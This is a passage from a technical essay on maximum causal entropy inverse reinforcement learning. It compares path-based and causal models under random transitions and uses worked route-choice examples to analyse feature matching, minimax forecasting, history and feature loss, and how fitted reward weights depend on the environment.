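The solution is exp(θ) = 2, or θ ≈ 0.69. The three trajectories then have probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The model takes the shortcut 60% of the time, and the crossing is open on two thirds of those trips.

No policy can produce this distribution, because the driver's choices have no effect on the crossing. If the model's action probabilities are used on the real road, the crossing is open half the time and the average feature is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The fitted distribution matches the observed 0.4 only because it treats the crossing as open more than half the time.

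Even with unlimited data, if a driver takes the shortcut with probability x, the path model converges to a shortcut rate of (1 + x)/3. That rate is 67% for a driver who always takes the shortcut and 33% for one who never does. The model fits the driver exactly only when x = 1/2, where θ = 0. The causal model can represent any rate strictly between 0 and 1, and approaches 0 or 1 as its weight diverges.

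The path model's limit is still a KL projection, the distribution p_θ closest to the demonstrator's trajectory distribution, at a divergence of 0.139 nats. But most of the distributions p_θ are impossible in this environment.

### Why the path model is optimistic

The two models differ in how they value an action with a random outcome:

causal model: Q_t(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + E[V_{t+1}(s′)]

path model: Q_t(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + β log E[exp(V_{t+1}(s′) / β)]

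The second expression is never smaller than the first, and they are equal only when every possible next state has the same value. When the values are close together, the difference is approximately their variance divided by 2β. At the causal model's weight of 2.77, the shortcut's expected reward is 1.39, but its score under the path model is log(½ × 16 + ½) = 2.14. The path model would then give the shortcut a probability of 89%, so matching the observed average requires a smaller weight.

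Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the same path distribution by treating control as inference. Each step has a binary variable for whether it was "optimal", which is true with probability proportional to the exponential of the step's reward, and the model conditions on every step being optimal. This overrepresents lucky outcomes. For example, suppose 100 trips take the main road and 100 take the shortcut, and 50 of the shortcut trips save time because the crossing is open. Since exp(θ) = 2, conditioning is equivalent to keeping all the trips that saved time and half of the others. That leaves 50 trips on the main road, 50 through an open crossing and 25 held up at a closed one, which are the path model's proportions of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

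The problem is clearer when losses are large. In an example from Gleave and Toyer, an agent can take a safe route that always reaches a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that is equally likely to lead to the goal or to a state worth −100. The shortcut's expected reward is −49.5, but the path model scores it at log(½e + ½exp(−100)), or about 0.31. Without discounting, the model gives the shortcut a probability of one third and the bad outcome almost no probability. Making the loss worse barely changes the score, because the successful branch alone keeps it above 1 − log 2.

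The path recursion remains optimistic even at low temperatures. As the temperature β falls towards zero, it values each action by its best possible outcome, however unlikely, whereas the causal recursion becomes ordinary dynamic programming, which maximises expected reward.

This optimism is separate from the "bonus entropy" that, according to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), causal entropy removes. A policy that maximised the total entropy of a trajectory, including the environment's own randomness, would favour actions with random outcomes. At θ = 0, this policy would take the shortcut two thirds of the time, because the crossing adds log 2 to its entropy. The path model takes the shortcut half the time at θ = 0, and its bias appears only when the reward depends on the outcome of the crossing.

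### The same problem with one constraint removed

The original derivation of the path model for random transitions was partly heuristic. Ziebart and colleagues imagined drawing the outcome of every action in advance. Each set of draws makes the environment deterministic, so the exponential formula applies, and averaging over the draws gives a distribution over paths. They described this average as generally intractable, so they simplified it by assuming that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour and that the normalising constant is the same for every set of draws.

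In the crossing example, the average is easy to compute without that assumption. It matches the observed feature at θ = 1.39. The driver then takes the shortcut on 80% of days when the crossing will be open and 50% of days when it will be closed, so the choice depends on information that is not yet available. The normalising constants are 5 on open days and 2 on closed days, so the assumption fails here too.

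Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived the path model without this heuristic step. They minimise D(p || q) over all trajectory distributions p whose average features match the observed ones, where q contains only the starting and transition probabilities. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives log p(τ) = log q(τ) + θ·φ(τ) + constant, which is the path model with β = 1. If q also includes a baseline policy, the same problem gives relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning (2011).

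Their objective also shows how the path model is related to the causal one. Any path distribution p can be split into action probabilities and transition probabilities. If p starts from the true starting distribution, the objective becomes

D(p || q) = −(causal entropy of the actions under p) + (expected KL divergence from p's transitions to the true ones)

If p must use the true transitions, the second term is zero, and minimising D(p || q) is the same as maximising causal entropy subject to feature matching. The path model lets p change the transitions, with the second term as a penalty for doing so. In the crossing example, the path model has a causal entropy of 0.673 and a penalty of 0.034 for making the crossing open more often, for a total of −0.639. The causal model does not change how often the crossing opens, and its total is −0.500.

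Levine corrects the inference account with the same constraint, by searching for the best approximation to the conditioned distribution among distributions that keep the true transitions. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also explains, this restores the soft Bellman recursion.

Snoswell and colleagues say that the path model can be interpreted as a policy that varies over time. When transitions are random, this is true only of the model's action probabilities. Its full distribution also contains altered transition probabilities, and the feature-matching guarantee applies to the action probabilities and altered transition probabilities together.

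The path model may still be reasonable if the demonstrator has some control over events that the analyst treats as random. A driver who knows the train timetable might find the crossing open on three quarters of shortcut trips. If the driver takes the shortcut 80% of the time, the average feature value would be 0.6. No policy can reach that value if the crossing is open half the time, so the causal model's weight would diverge, while the path model could match 0.6 with a finite weight. However, the path model makes the driver's control over the crossing depend on the size of the reward, and there is no particular reason to expect the timetable to work that way. Adding the timetable to the state would address the cause of the mismatch.

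### What the 2008 algorithm computes

The algorithm that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008 does not fit the path model exactly when transitions are random. Its backward pass computes action probabilities from the path model's optimistic values. Its forward pass combines these probabilities with the true transitions to compute how often the agent visits each state. Fitting the path model exactly would require using the altered transitions in the forward pass as well.

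In the crossing example, the algorithm's shortcut probability is (½exp(θ) + ½) / (1.5 + ½exp(θ)), and its feature expectation is half of that. Matching 0.4 requires exp(θ) = 7, or θ ≈ 1.95. At this weight the exact path model has a feature expectation of 0.7, so the gradient of its log likelihood is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3. Because the gradient is not zero, the algorithm has stopped at a weight that does not maximise the path likelihood.

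The methods give these results for the same driver:

| Method | Weight | Shortcut rate | Chance that the crossing is open on a shortcut trip | Average feature on the real road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | 2.77 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Path model, exact | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Average over advance draws | 1.39 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.325 |
| 2008 algorithm | 1.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

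The 2008 algorithm recovers the driver's policy here because there are only two actions, so the average feature determines how often the driver takes each one. If there is also a third road that always saves five minutes, and the driver takes the main road 20% of the time and each of the others 40%, the causal model again fits exactly because the third road and the shortcut have the same expected feature. The 2008 algorithm's policy takes the third road 37% of the time and the shortcut 43%, so it matches the average feature but doesn't have the highest causal entropy among policies that do.

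With several features, the algorithm's update may not be the gradient of any function. In the two-road example, let the second feature be a toll for using the shortcut, and let p be the probability of taking the shortcut. Raising the toll's weight changes the expected time saved at a rate of ½p(1 − p). Raising the weight on time, θ₁, changes the expected toll at a rate of p(1 − p) exp(θ₁) / (1 + exp(θ₁)). If the update were a gradient, these two rates would always be equal, but they are equal only at θ₁ = 0. The algorithm is therefore not minimising a divergence, so the projection theorem cannot describe its limit.

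Snoswell and colleagues prove the error with an environment in which the start and every transition are uniformly random, whatever the agent does. The algorithm correctly predicts that an agent would visit every state equally often. But the path model gives states with higher rewards more probability, so the algorithm's frequencies are wrong for that model whenever rewards vary between states. Snoswell and colleagues report that Ziebart confirmed in correspondence that the published algorithms are approximate.

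They also wrote an exact algorithm for the path model and compared it with the 2008 version and a 2010 revision on a 16-state grid with random transitions. Given 50 demonstrations, the exact algorithm had an error of 55 on a measure that compares the optimal policies for the learned and true rewards, against 634 and 597 for the older ones. This is evidence that fitting the path model with the approximation can make the learned reward much worse. The comparison did not include the causal model.

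### The sense in which the causal model is exponential

In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues argued for the causal model on the grounds that an agent can act only on what it knows at the time. Conditional random fields and similar sequence models treat all the information they condition on as available from the start. In a random environment, the agent doesn't know later states when it chooses, so they cannot influence the choice. Ziebart and colleagues considered the 2008 approach, which sums over the unknown future afterwards, inadequate for this setting.

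They replaced the usual conditional probability of actions given states with the causally conditioned probability, which is the product over time of each action's probability given only earlier actions and the states up to that point. This change provides the worst-case guarantee on forecasting loss and an interpretation as a softened version of optimal decision-making, both of which they say the 2008 approach lacks. In the crossing example, the causal model's expected loss when forecasting the driver's choice is 0.500 nats, compared with 0.592 for the path model's action probabilities.

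The causal model is exponential in a limited sense. With β = 1, the log probability of an action in a given state is θ times the expected features from that point on, plus the expected causal entropy of later actions, minus a constant for that state. Both expectations depend on the policy and therefore on θ. The log probability of a whole trajectory also contains the surprises, which depend on V_{t+1} and are generally nonlinear in θ.

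The original crossing example is too simple to show this. Its surprises are ±θ/2, so the causal model is still an exponential family, but its statistic is the expected time saved given the choice of road instead of the time actually saved. The curvature of J∗ is the variance of that statistic, 0.04. The variance of the time actually saved is 0.24. The other 0.20 comes from the crossing and adds sampling noise to the estimate.

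The nonlinearity appears when the driver makes another choice after a random event. Suppose an open crossing leads to a fork with a fast road that saves ten minutes and a slow one that saves none. The fork has value log(1 + exp(θ)). The log odds of the fast road against the slow one are θ. The log odds of the whole trip by shortcut and fast road against the main road are

θ − ½ log(1 + exp(θ)) − log 2

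This equals −1.04, 0.24 and 1.30 at θ = 0, 2 and 4. It rises by 1.28 and then by 1.05, whereas in an exponential family with θ as its parameter, equal changes in θ would change it by equal amounts. Reparameterizing θ cannot fix this, because any change that made these log odds linear would make the ones at the fork nonlinear.

The projection theorem still holds because it does not need an exponential family over trajectories. However, the surprises can make the likelihood loss nonconvex on finite data, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show.

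### Claims that depend on deterministic transitions

In the causal model, a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward only if transitions are deterministic. In the crossing example, the two shortcut trajectories have rewards of 2.77 and 0, but each has probability 0.4 because the driver made the same choice in both.

With random transitions, matching features in the exact path model also no longer guarantees that its policy earns the demonstrator's expected reward. The policy saves an average of three minutes a trip, while the driver saves four. The guarantee holds for the causal model, and for the 2008 algorithm when it finds a match, because both compute features under the true transitions.

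Maximum entropy estimation with the causal model converges to the policy closest to the demonstrator in KL divergence, whether transitions are deterministic or random. The same is true of the path model when transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed or conditioned on. Otherwise, the path model can be misspecified for a demonstrator that the causal model fits perfectly, like the driver at the crossing.

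These restrictions affect later methods too. Gleave and Toyer note that guided cost learning, which fits a reward using sampled trajectories, is based on the path model and well-founded only for deterministic transitions. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from the model's, can start from the causal model, but many of its main results also assume deterministic transitions.

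Mild randomness may cause little error. If the possible next states differ in value by 0.1 and are equally likely, the path model overvalues the action by only about 0.001 at β = 1. If they differ by 2.77, as in the crossing example, it overvalues the action by 0.75. The error depends on how much the agent stands to gain or lose from chance, relative to β. The path model can therefore be a poor fit for a road network with deterministic turns if the features include travel time and traffic is unpredictable.

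## What the limit keeps from the demonstrator's behaviour and what it loses

The projection policy has the same feature expectation as the demonstrator, so it earns the same expected return under every reward that is linear in the features. Where the features don't determine behaviour, the policy is as random as the matching constraint allows, so it can differ greatly from the demonstrator.

### Expected return inside and outside the features

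The guarantee on returns holds even when the reward is unknown. Suppose the driver with three routes to work loses 5 units of reward per unit of length. The driver and the projection policy both average 1.2 units of length, so both have an expected return of −6. If the driver instead enjoys driving and gains 2 units of reward per unit of length, both have an expected return of 2.4. Neither calculation uses the fitted weight of −0.693, which has the wrong sign in the second case.

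The features can include squares and products of measured quantities. Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2010 that matching the averages of these features preserves the expected value of any quadratic cost, such as a penalty on squared distance from the centre of a lane.

The guarantee covers the stochastic projection policy, but not the policy that is optimal for the fitted weights. Suppose a scenic road is worth 1 to a driver and the ordinary road is worth 0, but out of habit the driver takes the scenic road on only 40% of trips. The projection policy does the same, so both earn an average of 0.4 per trip. The fitted weight on the scenic road is log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, so a planner that maximises the fitted reward never takes the scenic road and earns 0.

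Linear dynamics with quadratic costs are an exception, because the soft-optimal policy is then the optimal controller plus random noise, and removing the noise cannot raise the expected cost. As Ziebart and colleagues pointed out, the optimal controller for the fitted cost therefore does at least as well as the demonstrator.

This guarantee does not hold for a reward outside the span of the features. Suppose the reward includes a penalty of c for each trip on the hazardous route. The driver never takes that route, but the projection policy takes it on 40% of trips and so loses 0.4c per trip on average. The recorded lengths put no limit on c. In general, the projection policy's return can be higher or lower than the demonstrator's because of any part of the reward that the features cannot express.

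A small trajectory KL divergence would limit the loss for every reward. If the total reward for a trip always lies within a range of width B, Pinsker's inequality implies that the two expected returns differ by at most B√(D/2), where D is the divergence. For the three-route driver, D is 0.555, so the bound is 0.53B. The largest possible difference is 0.4B, so the bound is fairly tight here, but it permits a large loss. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that a related bound may be vacuous under misspecification. For rewards inside the fitted class, they use the feature averages to bound the difference in returns, without requiring the trajectory distributions to be close.

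### The best forecast against the worst case

Many demonstrators can share one feature expectation. By Ziebart and colleagues' 2010 theorem, the projection policy is the forecast with the smallest worst-case log loss (the negative log probability of the actions that occur) over all of them. (The formula printed in their theorem omits the minus sign before the logarithm.)

They extended a result from Grünwald and Dawid's *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (2004) to actions taken in sequence. Grünwald and Dawid trace the log loss version back at least to Topsøe's 1979 work.

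When the weights θ_∗ are finite, the averaged equation behind the KL identity shows that the expected loss of forecasting with π_∗ depends on the demonstrator only through its feature expectation. The loss is therefore the same for every policy in the feature-matching set. That set includes π_∗, whose expected loss against itself is its own entropy, so the common value is H(π_∗). Grünwald and Dawid call a forecast whose expected loss is constant over the set an equalizer rule.

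If the demonstrator happens to be π_∗, the expected loss of any rival forecast q is H(π_∗) + D(P_∗ || P_q), which is larger than H(π_∗) unless q gives trajectories the same probabilities as π_∗ does. Every forecast that gives them different probabilities therefore has a higher worst-case loss than π_∗.

The forecast (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) has an expected loss of 1.055 nats per trip, both for the three-route driver and for a driver who takes the hazardous route 80% of the time and never takes the short clean one. A forecast of (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) reduces the loss to 0.61 for the driver who avoids the hazard but raises it to 2.16 for the driver who usually takes the hazardous route.

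The result also holds when the weights diverge. If the mean length is 1, the limiting forecast is an even split between the two short routes, and its loss is log 2 for every driver who always takes a short route.

### Whether the worst case is the right standard

Defenders of the method argue that a forecast should not include preferences the evidence does not support. Alkır and colleagues call the maximum causal entropy policy "the least biased explanation of the data". Ziebart's 2010 thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, recommends matching purposeful measures of behaviour and otherwise remaining as uncertain as possible.

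This argument is good when feature averages are all that anyone knows. If a road agency publishes the mean length of a driver's trips but not the routes, a mean of 1.2 fits both the driver who avoids the hazard and the one who seeks it. A forecast that favours either will do badly if the other is the real driver.

The argument is weaker when the analyst has the individual trips, as is usual in inverse reinforcement learning. If none of 10,000 trips used the hazardous route, the analyst can practically rule out a driver who takes it 80% of the time. The feature-matching set still contains that driver because only the average length defines the set, so the minimax forecast protects against demonstrators that the analyst can already rule out. The likelihood estimator uses every recorded action, but it converges to the same forecast because no model in the family treats the two short routes differently.

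The worst-case analysis also leaves out knowledge from outside the recordings. Suppose the analyst thinks the driver has a 90% chance of being someone who avoids the hazard and a 10% chance of being someone who seeks it out, with 20% of trips on the long route either way. Weighting the two cases by these probabilities gives a forecast of (0.72, 0.08, 0.2). If the analyst's beliefs are well calibrated, this forecast has an expected loss of 0.76 nats, compared with 1.055 for the minimax forecast, but its loss rises to 2.34 nats if the driver turns out to seek the hazard. Most forecasters who trusted their beliefs would probably accept that risk, and the theorem is not a reason to reject it.

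Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether anyone should maximise entropy. They say that people who already accept worst-case reasoning might think the result justifies maximising entropy, but that such reasoning has its own problems. They also warn that maximum entropy inference can conflict with Bayesian updating, the usual rule for revising probabilities as evidence arrives.

Another objection is that log loss does not measure harm. The driver's misfit is 0.555 nats whether the unlit stretch has a pothole or a cliff edge, but the harm from copying the projection policy, 0.4c, grows with the danger. Log loss suits data compression, where it corresponds to the length of a coded message, and some kinds of betting.

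Other losses can lead to other forecasts. For any loss function, Grünwald and Dawid define a generalised entropy as the smallest expected loss that someone who knows the true distribution can achieve. Under broad conditions, the distribution in the set that maximises this entropy leads to the minimax decision for that loss.

For example, suppose three roads have tolls of 0, 1 and 2, and a driver pays 0.2 on average. The minimax forecast under log loss gives the roads probabilities of (0.826, 0.147, 0.026). Under the Brier score, which adds up squared errors in the probabilities, the forecast is (0.8, 0.2, 0). Both forecasts use the same evidence, but only the one under log loss gives the driver any chance of taking the most expensive road.

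### Separating the effects of the state and the features

The remaining misfit, D(P_E || P_∗) = H(π_∗) − H(π_E), has two possible sources. The demonstrator may use parts of its history that the state omits, or the features may be too coarse to describe what it does in each state. A third policy separates these effects:

π_M(a | s, t) = P_E(s_t = s, a_t = a) / P_E(s_t = s)

This is the fraction of the time the demonstrator takes action a when it is in state s at step t, regardless of how it got there. In states the demonstrator never reaches at that step, any choice will do. The policy π_M is Markov and has the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Both policies start from the same distribution of states. If their state frequencies agree at one step, their action frequencies in each state agree too, so the transitions produce the same state frequencies at the next step.

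Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, say that most imitation algorithms search only among Markov policies partly because such a policy exists.

Adding and subtracting H(π_M) gives

D(P_E || P_∗) = [H(π_M) − H(π_E)] + [H(π_∗) − H(π_M)]

The history loss is H(π_M) − H(π_E), where H(π_M) is the average uncertainty about each action given the current state and time, and H(π_E) is the average uncertainty given the whole history. It equals the sum over time of the conditional mutual information between the action and the past, given the current state. It is never negative, and it is zero when the past does not help predict the action beyond what the current state and time already provide.

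The difference H(π_∗) − H(π_M) is the feature loss. The features depend only on states, actions and possibly time, so π_M has the same feature expectation as the demonstrator and belongs to the feature-matching set. By the entropy formula, the feature loss equals D(P_M || P_∗), where P_M is the trajectory distribution of π_M, so it is never negative. It is zero when the model family can reproduce π_M exactly or get arbitrarily close to it.

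An analyst can always remove the feature loss by using one-hot features, one for each combination of state, action and time, equal to 1 when that combination occurs and 0 otherwise. The feature expectation is then the occupancy measure. The occupancy measure determines a Markov policy except in states the policy never reaches, so the projection policy is π_M.

Neither one-hot features nor a neural network reward reduces the history loss if the reward depends only on the current state, action and time, because the soft-optimal policy for any such reward ignores the rest of the past. To reduce the loss, the analyst has to add information about the past to the state. Ziebart and colleagues' 2010 formulation also allows features of whole histories, which have the same effect.

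History loss does not change the expected return under any reward that adds up over states, actions and times, because π_M has the demonstrator's occupancy measure. It matters only for quantities that depend on which events occur together in the same run. Feature loss can change expected returns under additive rewards, and it accounts for the entire 0.4c that the projection policy loses on the hazardous route.

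### Two turns that always agree

Suppose a demonstrator makes two turns, both left half the time and both right the other half. One feature equals 1 if the first turn is left, and another equals 1 if the second is left, so the feature expectation is (0.5, 0.5).

Both fitted weights are zero, so the projection policy chooses each turn by an independent fair coin toss. It gives probability 1/4 to each of left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right, so half its probability is on sequences the demonstrator never produces. The projection policy's entropy is 2 ln 2 and the demonstrator's is ln 2, so the misfit, which is the difference between them, is ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

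Whether this is history loss or feature loss depends on what the state records. If the state contains only the step number, π_M is also a pair of fair coin tosses, and all the misfit is history loss, as it is for the commuter.

If the state at the second step also records the first turn, the demonstrator's policy is Markov and equals π_M, so the whole misfit is feature loss. The projection policy is the same as before because the features still count left turns separately, but the analyst can now fix the misfit by adding a feature for repeating the first turn. Because the demonstrator always repeats, the weight on that feature diverges and the policy converges to the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator repeated the turn only 90% of the time, the weight would be finite (log 9 ≈ 2.20 with β = 1) and the fit would be exact.

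The table compares this demonstrator with two earlier ones and adds a driver for whom both kinds of loss occur. That driver picks Monday's route with probabilities 0.8, 0 and 0.2 and always repeats it on Tuesday. The only feature is total length.

| Demonstrator | What the state records | H(π_E) | H(π_M) | H(π_∗) | History loss | Feature loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-route driver, one trip | Start of trip | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.055 | 0 | 0.555 |
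| Commuter who repeats Monday's route 90% of the time | Day | 1.018 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0.368 | 0 |
| Two turns that agree | Step | 0.693 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Two turns that agree | Step and first turn | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Three-route driver who repeats Monday's route | Day | 0.500 | 1.001 | 2.110 | 0.500 | 1.109 |

For the driver in the last row, one-hot features would remove 1.109 of the 1.609 nats. Removing the rest would require recording Monday's route in the state and adding features that use it.

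### The variance of returns

The demonstrator whose two turns always match makes either no left turns or two, so the number of left turns has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. Under the projection policy, the mean is still 1, but the variance is 0.5. If each left turn adds a ten-minute delay, the policy gives the correct average delay but produces twenty-minute delays less often than the demonstrator does.

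Lazzati and Metelli study this problem for demonstrators who care about risk. They measure the error by the Wasserstein distance, the area between two cumulative distribution functions. In the two-turn example, the projection policy's distribution of the number of left turns is at a distance of 0.5 from the demonstrator's. The best policy that ignores the first turn still has a distance of about 0.41. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in at least one problem with three steps and rewards between 0 and 1, every Markov policy's return distribution is at least 0.5 from the demonstrator's.

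They solve this by letting the policy depend on the total reward so far as well as on the state and time. There is always a policy of this form that reproduces the demonstrator's return distribution exactly. To keep the number of possible totals manageable, they round each reward to a grid, which adds an error of at most the number of steps times the grid spacing.

Most of their analysis assumes a known reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, where the reward is unknown, the analyst could instead add running totals of the features to the state. That would remove the history loss in the two-turn example, because the number of left turns so far reveals the first turn. But the projection policy would still choose each turn by a separate coin toss unless the analyst also added a feature that depends on the running total.

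Coarse features can distort the variance even when there is only one decision. If a driver takes roads with tolls of 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the toll is the only feature, the projection policy takes each road with probability 1/3. This raises the variance of the toll from 0.2 to 0.67.

### Differences between pooled demonstrators

Recordings often come from several people. In 2008, for example, Ziebart and colleagues fitted one set of weights to trips by 25 taxi drivers. A pooled dataset can have history loss even if no individual driver uses the past, because a driver's early choices are evidence of who is driving.

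Suppose one driver turns left 90% of the time at each of two junctions, another turns left 10% of the time, and each contributes half of the recordings. With the number of left turns as the feature and β = 1, the model fits each driver perfectly when fitted to them separately, with weights of 2.20 and −2.20. When fitted to the pooled recordings, it has a weight of zero and turns left with probability 50% at each junction, independently of the other turn. Both turns go the same way in 82% of the recordings but only 50% of the time in the model. The history loss is 0.22 nats.

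The loss can grow with the length of the trip. If one driver always turns left and the other always turns right, the history loss is ln 2 for two turns but 9 ln 2, or 6.24 nats, for ten. For ten turns, the projection policy gives 99.8% of its probability to sequences that neither driver takes. Fitting the drivers separately would solve the problem, as would recording the driver's identity in the state and giving each driver separate features.

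### Things the demonstrator never does

The model loses the driver's avoidance of the hazardous route because its features are too coarse. Gleave and Toyer explain that the entropy bonus lets the model treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. But the same randomness also replaces consistent choices that the features do not describe. The driver always chooses the clean route over the hazardous one, but the model chooses each with equal probability.

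What a demonstrator avoids can also depend on history. Suppose a nurse gives each patient exactly one dose of a drug, at the morning or the evening round with equal probability. If the state records only the round, the projection policy gives a dose at each round with probability 1/2. The average is still one dose per patient, but a quarter of patients get two doses and a quarter get none. The nurse and the policy earn the same expected reward under any reward that is linear in the number of doses, but no such reward can represent the danger of a double dose.

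The misfit limits how often this can happen. If the demonstrator never produces any trajectory in some set B, then

P_∗(B) ≤ 1 − exp(−D(P_E || P_∗))

This follows because grouping trajectories into those inside B and those outside it cannot increase the KL divergence. The nurse's misfit is ln 2, so the bound is 1/2, which is exactly how often the projection policy gives the wrong number of doses. For the hazardous route, the bound is 0.43 and the true value is 0.40. To use the bound, the analyst needs an estimate of the demonstrator's entropy.

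### How the list of actions affects the answer

Where information is missing, the projection policy maximises entropy, which depends on how the analyst lists the possible actions. Suppose the map in the three-route example lists the hazardous road twice, perhaps because it records two identical lanes as separate roads. The driver's behaviour and the mean length of 1.2 don't change, but the model now divides the 80% of trips on short routes equally among three options. The table shows the results with β = 1, after merging the duplicates.

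| Map | Clean | Hazardous | Long | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each road listed once | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | −0.693 |
| Hazardous road listed twice | 0.267 | 0.533 | 0.200 | −0.288 |
| Clean road listed twice | 0.533 | 0.267 | 0.200 | −0.288 |
| Long road listed twice | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | −1.386 |

Listing the hazardous road twice raises its predicted share from 40% to 53%, and listing the clean road twice lowers the hazardous road's share to 27%. Listing the long road twice leaves the predicted shares unchanged but doubles the weight, because a larger penalty is needed to keep the two copies at 20% in total. The mean length is still 1.2 in every row.

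Duplicate options can also spoil an exact fit. The original model exactly fits a driver who takes the three routes with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the map lists the hazardous road twice and the driver uses the copies equally often, no weight on length fits the driver's behaviour. The model then predicts the hazardous road 53% of the time, although the driver takes it 40% of the time. A duplicate further along a route can have a similar effect, because the extra option raises the value of every earlier turn that leads to it.

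The general definition of entropy makes this dependence explicit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define it relative to a reference measure λ on the actions, and the soft-optimal policy becomes

π_θ(a | s) = λ(a) exp((Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s)) / β)

The usual model sets λ(a) = 1 for every action. Setting it to 1/2 for each of two identical copies of an action restores the original forecast. Changing λ is equivalent to adding β log λ(a) to the reward for each action. The projection theorem holds for every choice of λ, but the model family depends on λ, and the projection policy may too.

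With continuous actions, there may be no obvious choice of reference measure. Suppose a driver can choose any speed from 30 to 60 km/h, and all weights are zero. If the analyst uses a uniform reference measure over speed, the model gives a 50% chance of driving faster than 45 km/h. If the reference measure is uniform over minutes per kilometre instead, the chance is 33%.

The minimax theorem has the same dependence. As Grünwald and Dawid note for log loss, changing the reference measure changes the decision problem. If the map lists the hazardous road twice, the forecaster must also predict which copy the driver will use, and the minimax forecast gives that road more probability. If the loss instead depends only on which physical road the driver takes, the minimax forecast is again (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

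An analyst can use this freedom to include prior knowledge. Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning measures departures from a baseline policy, and Snoswell and colleagues show that the path model corresponds to a uniform baseline when all trajectories have the same length. In the three-route example, suppose other drivers take the clean, hazardous and long routes with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. With this baseline, matching a mean length of 1.2 gives (0.686, 0.114, 0.2), much closer to the driver's choices than the usual projection. A baseline that never takes the hazardous route would reproduce those choices exactly, but the analyst would have supplied the avoidance instead of learning it from the driver.

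## Whether the fitted reward weights describe preferences

A person with fixed preferences can produce different pseudo-true weights in different environments, because the weights depend on the transitions, starting states and available options as well as on the demonstrator. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal for some reward in the class and there are no flat directions, the estimator recovers the same weights in every environment. Otherwise, the weights on the included features also compensate for missing features, by an amount that depends on the environment.

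### The same driver on different maps

Suppose the three-route driver prefers shorter routes, with each unit of length lowering the driver's reward by 1.386, and refuses hazardous routes. Suppose also that β = 1. Since exp(−1.386) = 1/4, the driver is a quarter as likely to take a long route as any given clean short one. On a map with k clean short routes, h hazardous short routes and one long route, the driver takes the long route with probability 1/(4k + 1).

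Length is still the only feature, so the model treats all k + h short routes alike and gives the long route probability exp(θ) / (k + h + exp(θ)). Setting the two probabilities equal gives

exp(θ_∗) = (k + h) / (4k)

or θ_∗ = −1.386 + log(1 + h/k). The second term is the error.

| Clean short routes | Hazardous short routes | Driver's use of the long route | Fitted weight on length | Model's use of hazardous routes |
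|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.200 | −1.386 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.111 | −0.981 | 0.296 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.200 | −0.693 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.200 | +0.223 | 0.640 |

The third row is the original example. In the last row the weight has the wrong sign, so the driver appears to prefer longer routes. Five short routes together get 80% of the trips, or 16% each, and one long route gets 20%. Because length is the model's only feature, it can fit the long route's larger share only with a weight that favors length.

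The fitted length weight also depends on how strongly the driver avoids hazard. If a hazardous route lowers the driver's reward by c instead of being ruled out, then exp(θ_∗) = (k + h) / (4k + 4h exp(−c)). With one route of each kind, the fitted length weight is −1.006 for c = 1 and −0.742 for c = 3, although the driver's actual length weight is −1.386 in both cases.

Transitions can have the same effect. Suppose the driver first chooses between the long route and a short route through the old town. An unlit lane in the old town is open with probability p, and when it is open the driver can take either the lane or a clean street of the same length. The driver never takes the lane, so how often it is open doesn't affect the driver's choices. But the model assigns a value of log 2 to a choice between two equally long streets, so its value for the old town is p log 2 higher than the driver's.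 The fitted weight is −1.386 + 0.693p, so it changes with p even though the driver's behaviour does not.

When one set of weights has to cover several starting states, the fitted weights can depend on how often each state appears in the data. Suppose the driver's home has one clean and one hazardous short route, and the office has one clean short route and four hazardous ones. The driver takes the long route on 20% of trips from either place. The fitted weight is −0.623 if 90% of the recorded trips start at home and −0.298 if half of them do. In the second case, the model predicts the long route on 27% of trips from home and 13% from the office, which averages to the correct 20%.

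An analyst can test the weights by refitting them to trips from one starting point at a time. If the weights change by more than sampling error, no single set of weights explains the driver's choices. Stable weights are weaker evidence that a single set does, because two starting points with the same ratio of hazardous to clean routes would give the same wrong weights.

### Planning with the weights somewhere else

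The projection policy is still safe to reuse in the environment the data came from, but only in the sense that it has the same expected return as the demonstrator under every reward that is a linear combination of the features. On the map with four hazardous routes, its mean route length is 1.2, the same as the driver's, even though the fitted weight has the wrong sign.

In a new city that offers one clean short route and one long one, the driver would take the long route 20% of the time. The soft-optimal policy takes it 33% of the time with the weight −0.693 and 56% of the time with +0.223. A planner that maximises the fitted reward would take the short route with the first weight and the long route with the second.

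The correct length weight would not solve the problem either. Suppose another city has a short route with a hazard and a long route without one. The driver would always take the long route, but a planner that uses the driver's true length weight of −1.386 and has no feature for hazard would always take the short one.

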